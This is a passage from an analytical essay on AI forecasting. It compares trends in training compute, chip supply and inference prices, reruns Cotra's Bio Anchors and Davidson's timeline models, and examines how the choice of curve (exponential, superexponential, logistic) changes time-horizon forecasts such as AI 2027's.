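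Using better data removes two of the 14 excess doublings, or six if the extreme runs count as a fault in the data. Capping the cost at $20 billion removes nine to 13. These corrections overlap because the AlphaGo runs, which made the trend line steep, cost far more than any earlier runs, and spending could not keep rising at that pace. Starting from AlphaGo Zero also raises the forecast, so starting from a more typical run would attribute more of the error to the data. Still, most of the error came from extending a growth rate that nobody could pay for, as Carey had shown with figures available in 2018.

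The "AI and Compute" trend stopped holding almost immediately. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 post, found that the computing power used in the largest training run had doubled less than once since 2018, when the trend implied about ten doublings. AlphaGo Zero held the record for the largest run until August 2021.

### The trend since 2020

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is four to six times a year, or a doubling every 6.0 to 4.6 months. The record training compute for any AI system doubled about every eight months from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4. Language models grew faster because they started well below AlphaGo Zero in 2020, so part of their growth was catching up.

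The series is longer than OpenAI's was, but its most recent figures are similarly weak. The five largest language models now use about 10,000 times as much compute as the five largest of 2020. If all the recent estimates were ten times too high, the true growth would be about 3.3 times a year instead of five, and if they were all ten times too low, it would be about 7.5 times.

This uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether the trend has continued since early 2025. The AI Futures Project's best guess in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but it described its uncertainty as extremely wide. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5,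 because its spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

On this evidence, no training run has clearly used more computing power than GPT-4.5's, although Grok 4's may have. If growth paused for a year, the largest run would be one-fifth of the size the trend predicts. That gap is smaller than the error range of most estimates for unpublished runs, so a forecaster could miss a stall of more than a year, or see one that never happened.

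The present rate also depends on things that can't grow forever. Epoch AI estimates that training cost grows 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year. Together these imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate. A cost that rises 3.5-fold a year increases a hundredfold in less than four years, so Carey's question about who will pay applies again, though the rate is slower than in 2018. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that longer training runs contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Companies can't keep lengthening runs if they want to release new models every few months, and Epoch AI expects that an end to this trend could slow compute growth after 2027.

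### Chips and the capacity to run agents

Chip sales are easier to estimate than single training runs, because chip companies report their revenue. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90% range from 676,000 to 930,000. Its estimates for other companies' chips are much less certain. Its range for a new Google chip in the same quarter was 16,000 to 72,000, and it advises readers not to take its ranges for Huawei's chips too literally.

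The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the success of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of chips.

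Forecasters can't substitute this rate for the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and new chips grow 2.5-fold, the run's share of new chips doubles every year. A run that needed 1% of them would need 32% five years later. In 2025 the leading companies outgrew the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold, while the world's newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold. Once a few companies use most of the chips, their compute can't grow faster than the total supply for long.

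Another rate applies to AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Computing capacity counts operations, while the agent figure also accounts for chips' memory and how fast they exchange data. Using the 2.6-fold rate to forecast how many agents the world could run in 2027 would therefore give too low a number, and the 4.6-fold rate would be misleading for forecasting the size of the largest training run.

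### The price of a fixed score

Researchers measure how fast AI gets cheaper by choosing a test and a score, finding the cheapest way to reach that score at different dates, and comparing the costs. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) applies this method to five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

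Across all five benchmarks, the price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. An earlier study by Epoch AI found a far wider range, from 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of competition mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another, and itself estimates that the price for a fixed score falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

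Some of this spread comes from when the measurement starts. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. A study of new scores will therefore find a faster decline than a study of old ones, even if both are accurate.

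Extending the early rate of 75-fold a year would repeat the mistake of 2018 on a smaller scale. At that rate, prices would fall about 5,600-fold over two years. If the quarterly decline instead slows steadily to the later rate, they would fall roughly 350-fold.

Investors may also be subsidizing some of the drop in price. In a comment on the article, Nils H. Lehr pointed out that AI companies make large losses with investors' money, and guessed that the curve would be much flatter if those losses were counted. Roodman and Bye compared AI with technologies such as electricity and batteries, which did not have the same backing. If companies later raise prices to cover their costs, some of the decline will reverse.

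### What the fixed-score price leaves out

Roodman and Bye's 13-fold figure applies to people who accept last year's quality and switch to the cheapest model that provides it. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked prices across the market, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. When Zhu followed the same models from month to month, prices fell about 10% a year. After Zhu adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, the decline was about 52% a year, or roughly twofold rather than 13-fold.

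Zhu adjusts prices for quality using benchmark scores, so faults in the scores affect the results. When Zhu left out the tests flagged for contamination, the ranking of the models hardly changed (its agreement with the original was 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the estimated yearly price decline changed by two-thirds. A price index depends on the gaps between models' scores as well as their order, so it can be unreliable even when the ranking is reliable.

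*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years and that of the middle class every 1.55 years, but that the price of flagship models shows no clear decline. One reason is that models that reason at length before answering cost, on average, 31.5 times as much as others.

Zhu found that the price per completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models use enough extra tokens to offset the lower price per token. None of these price series includes the time someone may have to spend checking the result.

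Total spending can rise while every price falls, because people use more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion at an annual rate, about 90 times the $433 million it spent in all of 2023.

Suppose an insurer checks claims with the best available model, which costs $10 per million tokens and uses 100,000 tokens per claim. A year later, the new best model costs the same per token but uses twice as many tokens per claim, and the insurer checks 20,000 claims instead of 10,000. By then, a small model matches the old model's accuracy at a thirteenth of the cost.

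| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the first year's accuracy, per claim | $1.00 | $0.08 | 13 times lower |
| Price of the best model, per million tokens | $10 | $10 | none |
| Cost of checking a claim with the best model | $1.00 | $2.00 | doubled |
| Insurer's total spending | $10,000 | $40,000 | four times higher |

All four rows can be measured correctly, so the error comes from using one row to answer a question about another. Suppose a forecaster assumes that AI will take over a job once the AI's cost falls a hundredfold. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, that takes 22 months. At the 4.7-fold rate for older scores it takes three years, and at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate more than six. If the cost per completed task stays flat, as it has in Zhu's recent data, AI never becomes cheap enough to take over the job.

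## Why did the Bio Anchors report put human-level AI in the 2050s?

The Bio Anchors report, Cotra's (2020) *Draft report on AI timelines*, estimated when a developer could first afford the computation to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra treated computation as the main obstacle because many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and only worked well once researchers had enough computing power. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released the report as a draft that did not state the funder's official view.

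### Computation needed and computation affordable

The first half of the model estimates how many FLOP it would take to train human-level AI with 2020 methods. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. That depends on what counts as the brain's training, so she used six answers, the "anchors", and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's summary of the report lists them.

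| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Training a network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
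| Long-horizon network | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. For a person, this may range from a second when learning to catch a ball to years when learning to run a company. Cotra called the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the report. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed as much as a nematode worm on average. The combined anchors give a median of about 10^35 FLOP.

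The second half estimates how much computation a developer could afford. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and level off after a millionfold fall. She also assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the probability that a developer can afford the computation needed. It came to about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

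A stripped-down version of the model gives nearly the same date. GPT-3, the strongest language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which is 12 factors of ten below the median requirement. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, the date formula becomes

years = 12 / log10(g)

Cotra's doubling times for spending and price imply that the compute a project can buy grows about 1.87-fold a year. Algorithmic progress of 30% a year, roughly the middle of her range, raises the effective growth to 2.4-fold. At that rate, the wait is 31 years, until 2051, and each factor of ten in the compute requirement adds 2.6 years.

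### Davidson's extension

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy kept this framework and added the effect of AI on AI research. Cotra had assumed that algorithms and hardware improve at steady rates. In Davidson's model, they improve faster when people spend more on research and when AI does part of it.

This required an estimate of what AI can do before it reaches human level. Davidson defined an early milestone, AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks (weighted by their value), and guessed that AI able to do all of them would need 10,000 times as much effective compute. In his model, the share of automated tasks rises with effective compute between those two points. He guessed that by the first milestone, AI would be speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 on a conservative view or 1.8 on a more aggressive one. Faster research raises effective compute,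 which lets AI automate more tasks and speed up research further.

The median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043, according to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote AI 2027. Davidson's median compute requirement, 10^36 FLOP, was as high as Cotra's, so the ten-year shift came from the feedback.

### Rerunning the forecast

In 2025, John Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander based his account of the error on that comparison. By those measurements, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, 3.6-fold from computation and 3.0-fold from algorithmic progress. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson assumed 3.6-fold growth, but Cotra's doubling times give about 2.4-fold, and Crox's figure for Davidson's model is 2.5-fold. Growth of 3.6-fold would put the simple formula's date at 2042, ten years before Cotra's median. Alexander's number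 may describe the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to rise rapidly, or it may be a slip, since it matches Epoch AI's rate for computation alone.

The table reruns the simple formula with one correction at a time.

| Inputs | Growth in computation | Algorithmic progress | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 1.87 | 1.3 | 2051 |
| Epoch AI's algorithmic progress only | 1.87 | 3.0 | 2036 |
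| Epoch AI's growth in computation only | 3.6 | 1.3 | 2038 |
| Both | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2032 |

Cotra's larger error was in algorithmic progress, but computation also grew much faster than she assumed. Alexander considers her estimates of spending and prices roughly correct, and notes that she did not account for training runs getting longer. He concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to today's expectations. In the simple formula, that correction removes 15 of the 19 years.

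The simple formula leaves out Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress, however. For the medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, she allowed the requirement to fall by at most a factor of 1,000. If the requirement halves every two years, it reaches that limit around 2040. If it falls threefold a year, it reaches the limit around the end of 2026, and after that only spending and hardware can close the gap. With the limit in place, the simple formula gives 2053 at either rate. In Cotra's full model the limit sets in gradually, so a faster rate would still bring the date forward somewhat. But Alexander's correction has the effect he describes only if the limit is also removed. With the limit kept, correcting only the growth in computation would give 2038, and correcting both rates would give 2036.

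The 2030 date that Alexander quotes for Davidson's model also depends on more than Epoch AI's growth rates. When Crox updated the growth rates, the date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. He also estimated that the AIs of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. That change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox then assumed that growth in spending and research would slow, and settled on about 2030, with scenarios from 2026 to 2035.

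The lower requirement therefore contributed at least as much as the faster growth. It is also much less certain, because the 2.5% is a judgement that Crox found hard to support with data. No one can yet say whether 2030 is right. Alexander's evidence for that date is that people in the field now expect it, so the rerun shows how the model would have matched current opinion, which could be wrong.

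### Where the 30% came from

Cotra wrote that she had done very little research into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who trained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. On trend, the computation needed halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 68% a year. The same paper reported that software for a standard kind of optimisation problem had halved its running time every 13 months over 21 years. Katja Grace's 2013 study of six other fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, though Cotra did not examine it in detail.

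She then lengthened the halving time to two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on improving their score on a narrow test, but nobody could yet work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She added that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would shorten the halving time instead.

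On a log scale, her adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the gap between 30% and 200% a year. The rest is the difference between the paper's 68% and Epoch AI's 200%. If she had used the paper's rate unchanged, the simple formula would have given 2044.

Hernandez and Brown's measurement seems to have been sound for what it covered, but it was a poor proxy for algorithmic progress in general. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements. Prices also fall much faster for newly reached scores than for old ones. The focus on image recognition was probably not the problem, because Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the computation it needed was halving every nine months, close to the rate for language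 models. Most of the error therefore came from the proxy, and the rest came from an interpretive choice that moved the number further in the wrong direction.

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress in language models agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: Epoch AI's estimate that the computation needed halves every eight months, about fourfold progress a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about threefold a year from *The Price of Progress*. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the one from *The Price of Progress* is inferred from prices after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. But the differences hardly affect the forecast. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the simple formula gives 2032 with the slowest rate and 2030 with the fastest.

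Epoch AI and others define algorithmic progress by a fixed level of capability, so they can measure it only for capabilities that AIs already have. Cotra needed a figure for a model that nobody had built, and estimating that figure from the measurements still requires a guess.

### The objections to the model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, criticizes the anchors themselves in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Brains and AIs use computation so differently, he argues, that we can't infer anything about how much AIs need from how much brains use. He points out that brains run on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. He also cites Moravec's forecast as a warning. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations a second, his estimate of the brain's speed, by about 2010. Supercomputers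 reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

Yudkowsky also argued that an estimate of the compute required, if based on the best method known today, will usually be too high, because people tend to find more efficient methods and rarely forget them. He also mentioned Platt's law, the joke that every AI forecast puts the event 30 years away, as Cotra's median in 2020 did.

He was right about the direction. Cotra had allowed for algorithmic progress, but at too slow a rate and with a limit on the total. The evidence on the anchors is more mixed. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods if algorithms improved threefold a year for five years. That is ten times the lifetime anchor. Nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed, so that anchor looks too low. The short-horizon anchor is still about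 a thousand times higher than Grok 4's adjusted figure.

Alexander replies that the anchors mattered little. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, and using only the most plausible one, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. This fits the simple formula. The medium-horizon median is about half an order of magnitude below the overall median, which moves the date by a little more than a year at Cotra's rate. At the measured growth rate, a full order of magnitude moves it by only about a year. But the argument assumes that the middle anchor is roughly right. Crox's requirement, which assumes the methods of 2022, is about 150 times lower. If Crox is right, averaging the middle anchor with those on either side does not help. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her requirements span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and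 doubts that the report should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

Yudkowsky had also expected people to look for new approaches if the existing one was going to take until 2050. Alexander thinks existing methods simply produced results sooner. He acknowledges that Cotra's model did not include the arrival in 2024 of AIs that use far more computation while answering a question, but he thinks the effect was too small to explain the forecast's error. A count of training FLOP leaves out this computation, so some of the progress since 2024 would look like a drop in the training computation required.

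The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue, since enough cheap computation will eventually meet almost any requirement. Alexander is not persuaded, because every forecast has background assumptions and AI seems likely to arrive before the law breaks down. But Nostalgebraist also said that a complicated model can depend on a few numbers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong ones. His example was the algorithmic progress figure, which later proved to have the largest error of the growth rates.

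Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AIs for dangerous behaviour, objected that Cotra had entered algorithmic progress and the halving time of computing prices as single values instead of ranges. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely. Ranges would have helped, though perhaps not enough. Grace's halving times for algorithmic progress, 13 to 36 months, were the widest range Cotra had evidence for, and they give dates from 2042 to 2052 in the simple formula. A forecaster would have given much weight to 2032 only by allowing for progress outside everything measured so far.

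Some defenders say that critics expect too much of the model. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, agrees in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that AI will almost certainly not be built the way the model assumes. He used the model to set limits on which timelines are reasonable. He gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036, and thought that more than 50% by 2036 would be hard to defend. A model that ignores known factors can still set such limits. But the limit on early dates has aged badly, and it depended on the same slow growth rates.

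### Did the date come first?

A reader commenting on Alexander's post at Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had largely determined the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had entered the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. The reader attributed this to the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not to dishonesty.

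Alexander answered that Cotra had little freedom over that input, because Hernandez and Brown's paper was the only real study of the question. Even if she had rounded its figure up instead of down, the date would have been far too late. His answer mostly holds, although Cotra also knew of Grace's study, whose rates were, if anything, slower.

The reader replied that the other inputs left plenty of room to adjust the forecast. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, and her update listed about five changes that shortened the forecast, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She attributed them largely to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than to events. The reader found this a little suspicious because opinion in the field was moving the same way, but admitted that the largest shift in opinion came with ChatGPT, after her update.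 Cotra (2022) also wrote that the model's original results had been close to her overall view at the time. That could mean that the results had shaped her view, or that she had chosen inputs until the results matched it.

The same spreadsheet can produce other dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, recalls changing each input he disagreed with and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the method yields 2030 as easily as 2050, people don't admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still play a central part. Published measurements now give forecasters less freedom to choose the growth rates, but the computation needed for transformative AI is still a matter of judgement. Crox's change to that estimate moved Davidson's date by eight years.

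## How much does the choice of curve change a forecast?

Two forecasters who agree on the latest measurement, the doubling time and the threshold can still give dates many years apart if they extend the trend with different curves. They often can't tell from the data which curve is right, because curves that nearly match over the measured years can diverge quickly afterwards.

### Five curves from one starting point

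The table extends AI 2027's starting value, an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, with curves that all reach about 30 minutes after 4.5 months. Every 4.5 months, the linear curve adds 15 minutes and the exponential curve doubles. In the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. A logistic curve looks exponential at first, then flattens as it nears a ceiling.

| Months | Linear | Exponential | Superexponential | Logistic, 10-hour ceiling | Logistic, 1,000-hour ceiling |
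|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min | 29 min | 30 min |
| 9 | 45 min | 60 min | 65 min | 56 min | 60 min |
| 18 | 75 min | 4 hours | 7 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 27 | 105 min | 16 hours | 104 hours | 6 hours | 16 hours |
| 36 | 135 min | 64 hours | 9,900 hours | 9 hours | 60 hours |
| 45 | 165 min | 256 hours | infinite | 10 hours | 204 hours |

After nine months, the five forecasts lie between 45 and 65 minutes. METR's confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to double it, so a single measurement at that point could not distinguish between them. The exponential curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold of 250 hours after 45 months, while the linear curve takes 375 years.

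A long history of data rules out some curves. The straight line in the table would have been at zero 4.5 months before the start, but METR's series goes back to models from 2019. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a fixed date.

More flexible curves are harder to rule out. Titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. The first was the type used in AI 2027, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last. The second was a curve he devised, in which growth keeps speeding up but the time horizon never becomes infinite. The two curves fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first reaches an infinite time horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

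A more elaborate analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached the same conclusion with a joint statistical model of the test results. Its candidate curves predicted data left out of the fit almost equally well and were similar over the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

To show how much freedom this leaves, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the data if you accept plausible reasons for ignoring some points. He endorsed none of them. Two reached Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2026, three reached it in mid-2027, mid-2029 and 2031, and one never did. The two earliest have already proved wrong, since no AI had an 80% horizon near 250 hours in mid-2026. The other four are still possible to some degree, although the one that never reaches the threshold looks doubtful, as the next part explains.

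### Why a logistic ceiling stays hidden

Let E be the value that a plain exponential would have reached by a given date. A logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling, L, and grows at the same initial rate will have reached about

E / (1 + E/L)

When the exponential curve's value, E, is a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic curve is only 9% below the exponential. When E equals the ceiling, the logistic curve is at half the ceiling. If measurements are uncertain by a factor of two, a forecaster can see the bend only once the logistic curve is about halfway up. Before that, a ceiling of 100 hours and one of 10,000 hours produce almost the same data.

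METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its series because it has seen no slowing, and when the data cover only the early part of such a curve, small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

Forecasters who want a logistic curve have to get its ceiling from outside the trend data. In a second version of their model, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that RE-Bench scores would level off at about 2.0. Their curve reached 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, in 2026. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted that date by about half a year.

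When Titotal let the fitting program choose the ceiling, it came out at a score of about 0.6, which AIs had nearly reached already. That can't be right, because a tenth of the human attempts scored above about 1.2, but the AI scores alone don't reveal the error. Titotal also pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach the milestone. He then found that the simulation never used the fitted curve. It used date ranges that each forecaster had entered by hand, and Lifland's extended to January 2031.

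The curve in titotal's set that never reaches the threshold is a logistic with a ceiling of 10 hours. A logistic curve's growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has reached. GPT-6 Astra's working-week result suggests an 80% horizon of roughly four to eight hours, if the 50% horizon is five to ten times longer, as in earlier measurements. With a 10-hour ceiling, growth should by now have slowed by at least 40%. The latest measurements show no such slowdown, so if the series has a ceiling, it is probably well above 10 hours.

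### The curve in AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic described their superexponential curve in words, as one in which "each successive doubling takes 10% less time". Titotal worked out the equation. Call the first doubling time T0 and the reduction α, here 0.1. The doublings take T0, then T0 × (1 − α), then T0 × (1 − α)^2, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of this series:

t = T0 × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

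Solving for n and doubling the starting value n times gives the time horizon at time t:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

As n grows, (1 − α)^n approaches zero and t approaches T0/α, so the curve fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, that time is 45 months, ending in December 2028. The formula gives no meaningful values for later dates. When titotal entered the year 2030, he got a negative number with an imaginary part.

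The superexponential curve becomes infinite after a time T0/α, which doesn't depend on the starting value or the threshold. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, tested this by changing the starting horizon in the published simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. In the formula alone, the superexponential curve takes 29 months to reach 250 hours from 15 minutes and 45 months from 15 nanoseconds. The exponential takes 45 months and 17 years, respectively.

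The table shows how the reduction changes the wait for the two published thresholds, starting from 15 minutes and a 4.5-month doubling time.

| Each doubling takes | Months to 250 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Gap | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 71 | 168 | 96 | never |
| the same time | 45 | 73 | 28 | never |
| 5% less | 36 | 51 | 15 | 90 months |
| 10% less | 29 | 37 | 8 | 45 months |
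| 15% less | 24 | 28 | 4 | 30 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic set thresholds for a superhuman coder that differ by a factor of 80. On an exponential curve, this puts their dates more than two years apart, but on their superexponential curve the gap is only eight months. The two forecasters can therefore seem to agree when they have very different ideas of what a superhuman coder must be able to do. If growth turned out to be slower than exponential, which each thought 10% likely, the same difference in thresholds would put their dates eight years apart.

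Lifland gave the exponential and superexponential curves 45% probability each, while Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's account of its newer model, reports that the full old model, run with its median parameters, forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 with the superexponential curve, 20 months earlier than with the exponential one.

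### Titotal's critique and the replies

Titotal's main complaint, in June 2025, was that a curve with such strong consequences had little justification. The original model gave α no uncertainty and did not explain the figure of 10%. The caption of a graph on the AI 2027 website gave 15% instead, which would make the curve reach infinity 15 months sooner. The graph did not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that it didn't represent the model's typical results.

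In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland described the original choice of 0.9 for the ratio between doublings as crude and said it had seemed "roughly reasonable". For the newer model, he first estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what those estimates implied for the parameter, and then chose the value that matched them best. He also gave some weight to past data.

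His model document had given several reasons for expecting superexponential growth, including that METR's data showed faster growth since 2024. Titotal replied that a recent speed-up is weak evidence for this particular curve, since many other curves also speed up.

Another was that long tasks may need few skills beyond those needed for somewhat shorter ones. An AI that can handle a month's work has already learned to plan, notice mistakes and change course, so two months' work may not be much harder. With α at 10%, progress from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes about 60% as long as progress from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. Titotal was sceptical because language models learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. He thought an amateur following tutorials could do a week-long job, but a year-long one takes someone with years of experience.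 Neither side had a measurement of how much harder the longer tasks are.

The document also argued that companies now release models sooner after training. Titotal showed that this would count against the conclusion. If companies released older models seven months after training and release newer ones after one month, the newer release dates are closer together than the advances behind them, and growth looks faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

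The most ambitious argument is that the horizon must eventually become infinite. Lifland reasons that some future AI will beat the best human at practically every task, however long, so its success rate would not fall to 50% at any length. An exponential never becomes infinite, so he concludes that the trend must bend upwards at some point, and he expects the bend to begin gradually. Titotal objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, would mean a task that a person could finish only with infinite time.

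Even if Lifland is right, his argument doesn't show when the curve would become infinite. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why this should happen in 2027 and not in 2053. Lifland called the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the two biggest limitations of using time horizons, along with disagreement about the threshold. He also said that if AIs are getting better at long tasks in particular, their success rates should fall less steeply as tasks get longer, but that this did not seem to be happening yet.

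Lifland changed the model in May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared. He gave α a range, which moved the median by only a month, because spreading a parameter around the same central value mostly lengthens the tails. He also replaced the fixed chance of superexponential growth with one that rises as horizons get longer, which added five months.

Titotal thought the delayed start weakened the case, because if growth is still exponential today, the speed-up since 2024 can't be evidence for superexponential growth. Lifland argues that the case for superexponential growth is stronger at long horizons, and that anyone who starts the simulation from a tiny horizon should also lower the chance of superexponential growth there. That answers the nanosecond test, but the curve still depends on a judgement about tasks longer than any METR has timed.

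Titotal separately objected that the curve labelled exponential also bends upwards, because the model assumes that AI increasingly speeds up research. When he ran the model backwards, it showed progress in 2025 going about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%. A note added in December 2025 describes a bug in this part of the code. An AI halfway to superhuman coder was supposed to make progress 1.87 times faster, but the program used 3.06. Correcting the bug moved the median about nine months later.

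With Lifland's median parameters, their newer model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model did with its superexponential curve. About two of those years come from assuming that AI has a smaller effect on research before it reaches that level. The newer model still uses the superexponential curve, which Lifland now considers about 90% likely.

Since then the evidence on research speed has moved the other way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR had estimated progress at Anthropic at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. All of the forecasters then expected that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive in 2027. This evidence is about how much AI speeds up research. It does little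 to show whether a two-month task is nearly as easy as a one-month task, which α was meant to describe.

### Which years to fit

A forecaster who chooses a plain exponential still has to decide which years to fit. In *AGI Progress Journal* in February 2026, akimakimov listed two doubling times from METR, one for all years and one for 2023 onwards, and two of his own estimates for shorter periods. He applied each of them to Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% time horizon was about 70 minutes that month.

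| Period fitted | Doubling time | 250 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years | 183 days | January 2030 | March 2033 |
| From 2023 | 123 days | September 2028 | November 2030 |
| Since 2024, leading models only | 100 days | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| Last six months | 45.5 days | February 2027 | November 2027 |

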